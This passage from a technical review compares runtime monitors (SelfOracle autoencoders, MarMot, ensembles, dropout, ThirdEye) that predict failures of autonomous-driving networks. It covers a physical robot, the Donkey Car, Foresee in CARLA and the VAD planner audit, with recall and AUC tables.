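The table shows recall in percent, and its last two rows show the share of normal laps that had a false alarm. The robot's results are for the first and second circuits.

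| | SelfOracle, variational | SelfOracle, convolutional | MarMot, mirroring | Ensemble of 10 | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, image filters | 9 / 10 | 17 / 27 | 35 / 65 | 31 / 37 | 0 / 0 |
| Robot, changed surroundings | 10 / 10 | 18 / 11 | 44 / 56 | 11 / 11 | 0 / 0 |
| Robot, mutants | 0 / 0 | 12 / 9 | 100 / 100 | 53 / 33 | 50 / 33 |
| Udacity, weather and darkness | 100 | 18 | 54 | 26 | 17 |
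| Udacity, mutants | 79 | 48 | 43 | 22 | 46 |
| Robot, false alarms | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 7 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| Udacity, false alarms | 17 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Mirroring was MarMot's best version on the robot but not on the Udacity mutants, where the colour change predicted 88% of failures. Ayerdi and colleagues call the colour change "increase contrast", although they describe its settings as giving every pixel the same colour saturation. A developer would have to choose between the versions before seeing any failures.

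### Why SelfOracle missed most failures on the robot

The 100% result on Udacity is less impressive than it looks, because a monitor could again score perfectly on these recordings just by detecting bad conditions. The weather or darkness was present from the start, whereas the robot drove normally for about 20 seconds before a filter was applied. On average, the robot left the first circuit about seven seconds after a disturbance began and the second after about five, so a monitor had little time to react.

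The new circuits probably worsened SelfOracle's results as well. Its autoencoders were not trained on them, so even normal laps may have had high reconstruction errors. A threshold set on such laps would also be higher, which would keep false alarms at zero but reduce recall. Ayerdi and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, and suggest instead that the cause may be the difference between real and simulated images or how suddenly the disturbances began. Training a second set of autoencoders on the test circuits would show how much the unfamiliar circuits mattered.

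A lower threshold would not have solved the problem. For the variational autoencoder, the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate was between 0.26 and 0.52 on the robot, compared with 0.90 on the Udacity weather recordings. Random alarms would give 0.5. The robot figures may slightly understate the autoencoder's performance, because a longer recording has more chances to contain a high score. On the first circuit, normal laps averaged about 360 images, and recordings with changed surroundings only about 140. The mirror check had the same disadvantage on that circuit and still reached 0.55.

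The convolutional autoencoder came last in the original SelfOracle tests but was the best of SelfOracle's autoencoders on the robot. The Udacity results are therefore a poor guide to which autoencoder to use elsewhere.

The test also helps answer whether an ensemble can detect a fault that all its members share, which the 2024 re-test left open. For each of the robot's mutants, Ayerdi and colleagues trained ten networks with the same fault and measured their disagreement. These ensembles predicted 53% of the mutants' departures on one circuit and 33% on the other. In the 2024 re-test, the ensemble of 50 healthy networks predicted 93% of the mutants' failures. The vehicles, thresholds and ensemble sizes differ too much for a direct comparison, but lower figures are to be expected if networks trained with the same fault often agree on the wrong steering angle.

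Even in bad weather on Udacity, the ensemble did far worse than in 2024: its recall was 26%, compared with 100% for SelfOracle. The ensembles' lead therefore seems no more reliable than the ranking of SelfOracle and ThirdEye, which also reversed between studies.

Ayerdi and colleagues also recorded disturbances too mild to make the robot leave the track. The Udacity benchmark has no such test. SelfOracle's variational autoencoder raised no false alarms on these recordings, but it had also missed most of the dangerous disturbances. On the first circuit, the mirror check raised an alarm in 50% of the recordings with harmless filters and 35% of those with harmful ones. On the second circuit, the figures were 8% and 65%, so the check was useful there, a difference that a single score for both circuits would not show.

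For mutants, the mirror check ranked every recording that ended in a departure above every recording that did not. But the harmless mutants had milder faults, so the check may have detected how faulty a network was rather than when it would fail. It also raised alarms for 53% of the harmless mutant recordings on the first circuit and 23% on the second.

The robot's own computer was much slower than the desktop used in the 2024 study. Images arrived every 100 milliseconds, but a dropout prediction took 175 milliseconds, and the ensemble also took slightly longer than the interval between images. The fastest SelfOracle autoencoder took 11 milliseconds. On cheap hardware, a monitor that performs well on recordings could therefore be too slow to use.

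### Donkey Car

Donkey Car offers a 1:16-scale car and a simulator of it, so it is well suited to checking simulated results. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella used both in *Mind the Gap!* (2021) to study how well tests of lane-keeping networks carry over from simulation to a physical car, but they didn't test monitors. Nobody appears to have published results for an autoencoder or attention monitor in the Donkey Car simulator.

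*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for the physical car. It uses reconstruction error to correct a network that predicts from a camera image whether the car will still be safe a few steps later. Such networks tend to be too confident in unfamiliar conditions, so the correction lowers the prediction's confidence as the error rises.

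Mao and colleagues average the error over several frames and convert it to an anomaly score between 0 and 1. The score is 0 at or below the normal average and reaches 1 at two standard deviations above it. For the Gamma curve in SelfOracle's published example, the score would reach 1 at an error of 0.058, close to the 5% alarm threshold of 0.056. Unlike SelfOracle, Mao and colleagues also use the scores between 0 and 1, so a moderate rise in error can lower the confidence without triggering an alarm.

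They tested darkness, blur, a steering bias and a processing delay. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability of safety and how often the car was safe. If the car is safe in 70% of the cases where the network predicts 90%, the gap is 0.2. Their full method had an average error of 0.116, compared with 0.184 for the best existing method.

A steering bias or a delay does not alter the camera image directly, but Mao and colleagues found that reconstruction error captured most of these faults because the car soon went off course and the images became unfamiliar. A second score, based on the steering commands and the predicted motion, improved calibration very little. This suggests that a black-box monitor can detect faults outside the image once they affect the car's position, but it doesn't show that an alarm would come early enough. On the LeoRover, the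 variational autoencoder predicted none of the mutants' departures, even with no minimum warning time.

### Traffic in CARLA

CARLA simulates towns with vehicles and pedestrians, but most studies of monitors there have not tested whether they predict crashes. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) used a variational autoencoder and another anomaly detector to find unfamiliar images. It tested them on an emergency-braking system in simulated rain and on a driving network misled by lines painted on the road. Painted lines cover only part of the image, so they are in one respect harder to detect than snow. But the paper evaluates how well the detectors find unfamiliar inputs, not how well they predict crashes.

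The closest test of SelfOracle in traffic is its comparison with Foresee, a method by Naziri and Stocco for finding near misses. Foresee uses the recorded positions and speeds of the car and other road users to find vehicles that came within 10 metres of the car and pedestrians who came within 50. It then checks whether their paths crossed the car's. If not, it slightly varies the car's speed and turning rate and checks whether any of the resulting paths passes within two metres of the other road user. Finally, it ranks the riskiest moments.

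For each chosen moment, Foresee restarts a short stretch of the drive and either replaces the nearest road user with a similar one or gives a nearby vehicle a random steering angle. To compare forecasters, Naziri and Stocco kept this procedure but selected the moments where SelfOracle's variational autoencoder had high reconstruction error. In a third version, they selected the moments at random.

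The tests used two driving networks, InterFuser and Transfuser, in a sunny town, starting from collision-free drives. With up to four moments per drive and ten-second stretches, the average numbers of collisions were as follows.

| Driving network | Random | SelfOracle | Foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 33 | 65 | 94 |
| Transfuser | 21 | 23 | 28 |

With InterFuser, SelfOracle found twice as many collisions as random choice. Reconstruction error therefore seems to contain some information about risky traffic even when the weather doesn't change, perhaps because nearby vehicles are hard to reconstruct. With Transfuser, SelfOracle was barely better than random choice, and even Foresee's advantage was very small. An exhaustive search that restarted the InterFuser drives at every second found 233 collisions. SelfOracle found about 28% as many, and Foresee about 40%.

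These numbers are little evidence about alarms, because many of the collisions depended on a change to another road user and so do not show that the original drive was about to end in a crash. Naziri and Stocco also trained a new autoencoder for the town. The paper gives its training set as 151 images, probably a slip for 151,000. They tested Foresee in heavy weather too, but not SelfOracle, so SelfOracle remains untested in traffic and bad weather combined.

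Foresee's forecasts would also be harder to make on a real road. The simulator supplies exact positions, which a real car has to estimate from its sensors. Foresee also uses a finished recording to look up where everyone went, while a car on the road would have to predict those movements.

### Applying the method to current driving models

DAVE-2 only turns one camera image into one steering angle. The end-to-end models studied in driving research from 2025 and 2026 do much more. InterFuser and Transfuser combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and control speed as well as steering. VAD, which Advani and colleagues audited in 2026, plans the car's position at six points over the next three seconds and has to avoid other road users. VAD dates from 2023, so even this audit does not cover the newest models.

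Advani and colleagues tested monitors for VAD on nuScenes, a set of recorded real drives. They counted a plan as a failure if it was on average more than two metres from the human driver's path, or if it led to a collision that the driver's path avoided. VAD failed in 31% of 5,119 frames. They separately tested the monitors on plans that touched the edge of the road when the driver's path did not, which is closer to a lane-keeping failure. The table gives the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate, where 0.5 is chance.

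| Information used by the monitor | Large error or collision | Contact with road edge |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of front-camera features | 0.50 | – |
| Novelty of the internal overhead view | 0.53 | – |
| Internal planning signals | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Vehicle state, driving command and planned path | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Planning signals and all of the above | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Like SelfOracle, the first two monitors learned only what was typical in the training data, but they used the network's features instead of reconstruction error. The other three learned from examples of failure. Novelty did not help predict VAD's failures, which fits the earlier evidence that unfamiliar inputs and failures are different things. It worked better for LaneSegNet, a network that maps nearby lanes, where novelty in the overhead view reached 0.73 for predicting large errors in lane shape. This result is more encouraging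 for SelfOracle's approach because finding the lane is part of lane-keeping.

The VAD results weaken the case for white-box monitors, because adding internal signals to the vehicle state and planned path brought no measurable gain. But these results come from simple monitors on recorded drives, and Advani and colleagues did not test attention maps.

The audit also found that monitors could score well by recognizing turns, a shortcut similar to detecting rain instead of danger. Several monitors scored above 0.9 at predicting when the planned direction would differ from the driver's by more than 10°. The driving command alone, such as an instruction to turn, scored 0.80 because these errors were much more common in turns. Among strongly curved paths, all the monitors were close to chance. A similar check on Udacity would compare dangerous and harmless moments in rain of the same strength.

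Some parts of the Udacity method would carry over easily. Developers could still train an autoencoder on camera images and set a threshold from normal drives. They could also replace the autoencoder with a large, pretrained vision network. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that features from such networks were clearly better at detecting changes in driving images. But no one has tested whether a useful threshold exists for a whole city, with its traffic and varied roads.

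ThirdEye would need more redesign. Its attention map is the derivative of one steering angle, but VAD outputs a path of 12 coordinates. Developers would have to choose one coordinate, combine them, or compute a map for each. With 20 noisy copies of every image, separate maps would require 240 derivatives per frame from a much larger network. Nobody has yet shown that such maps change before a crash.
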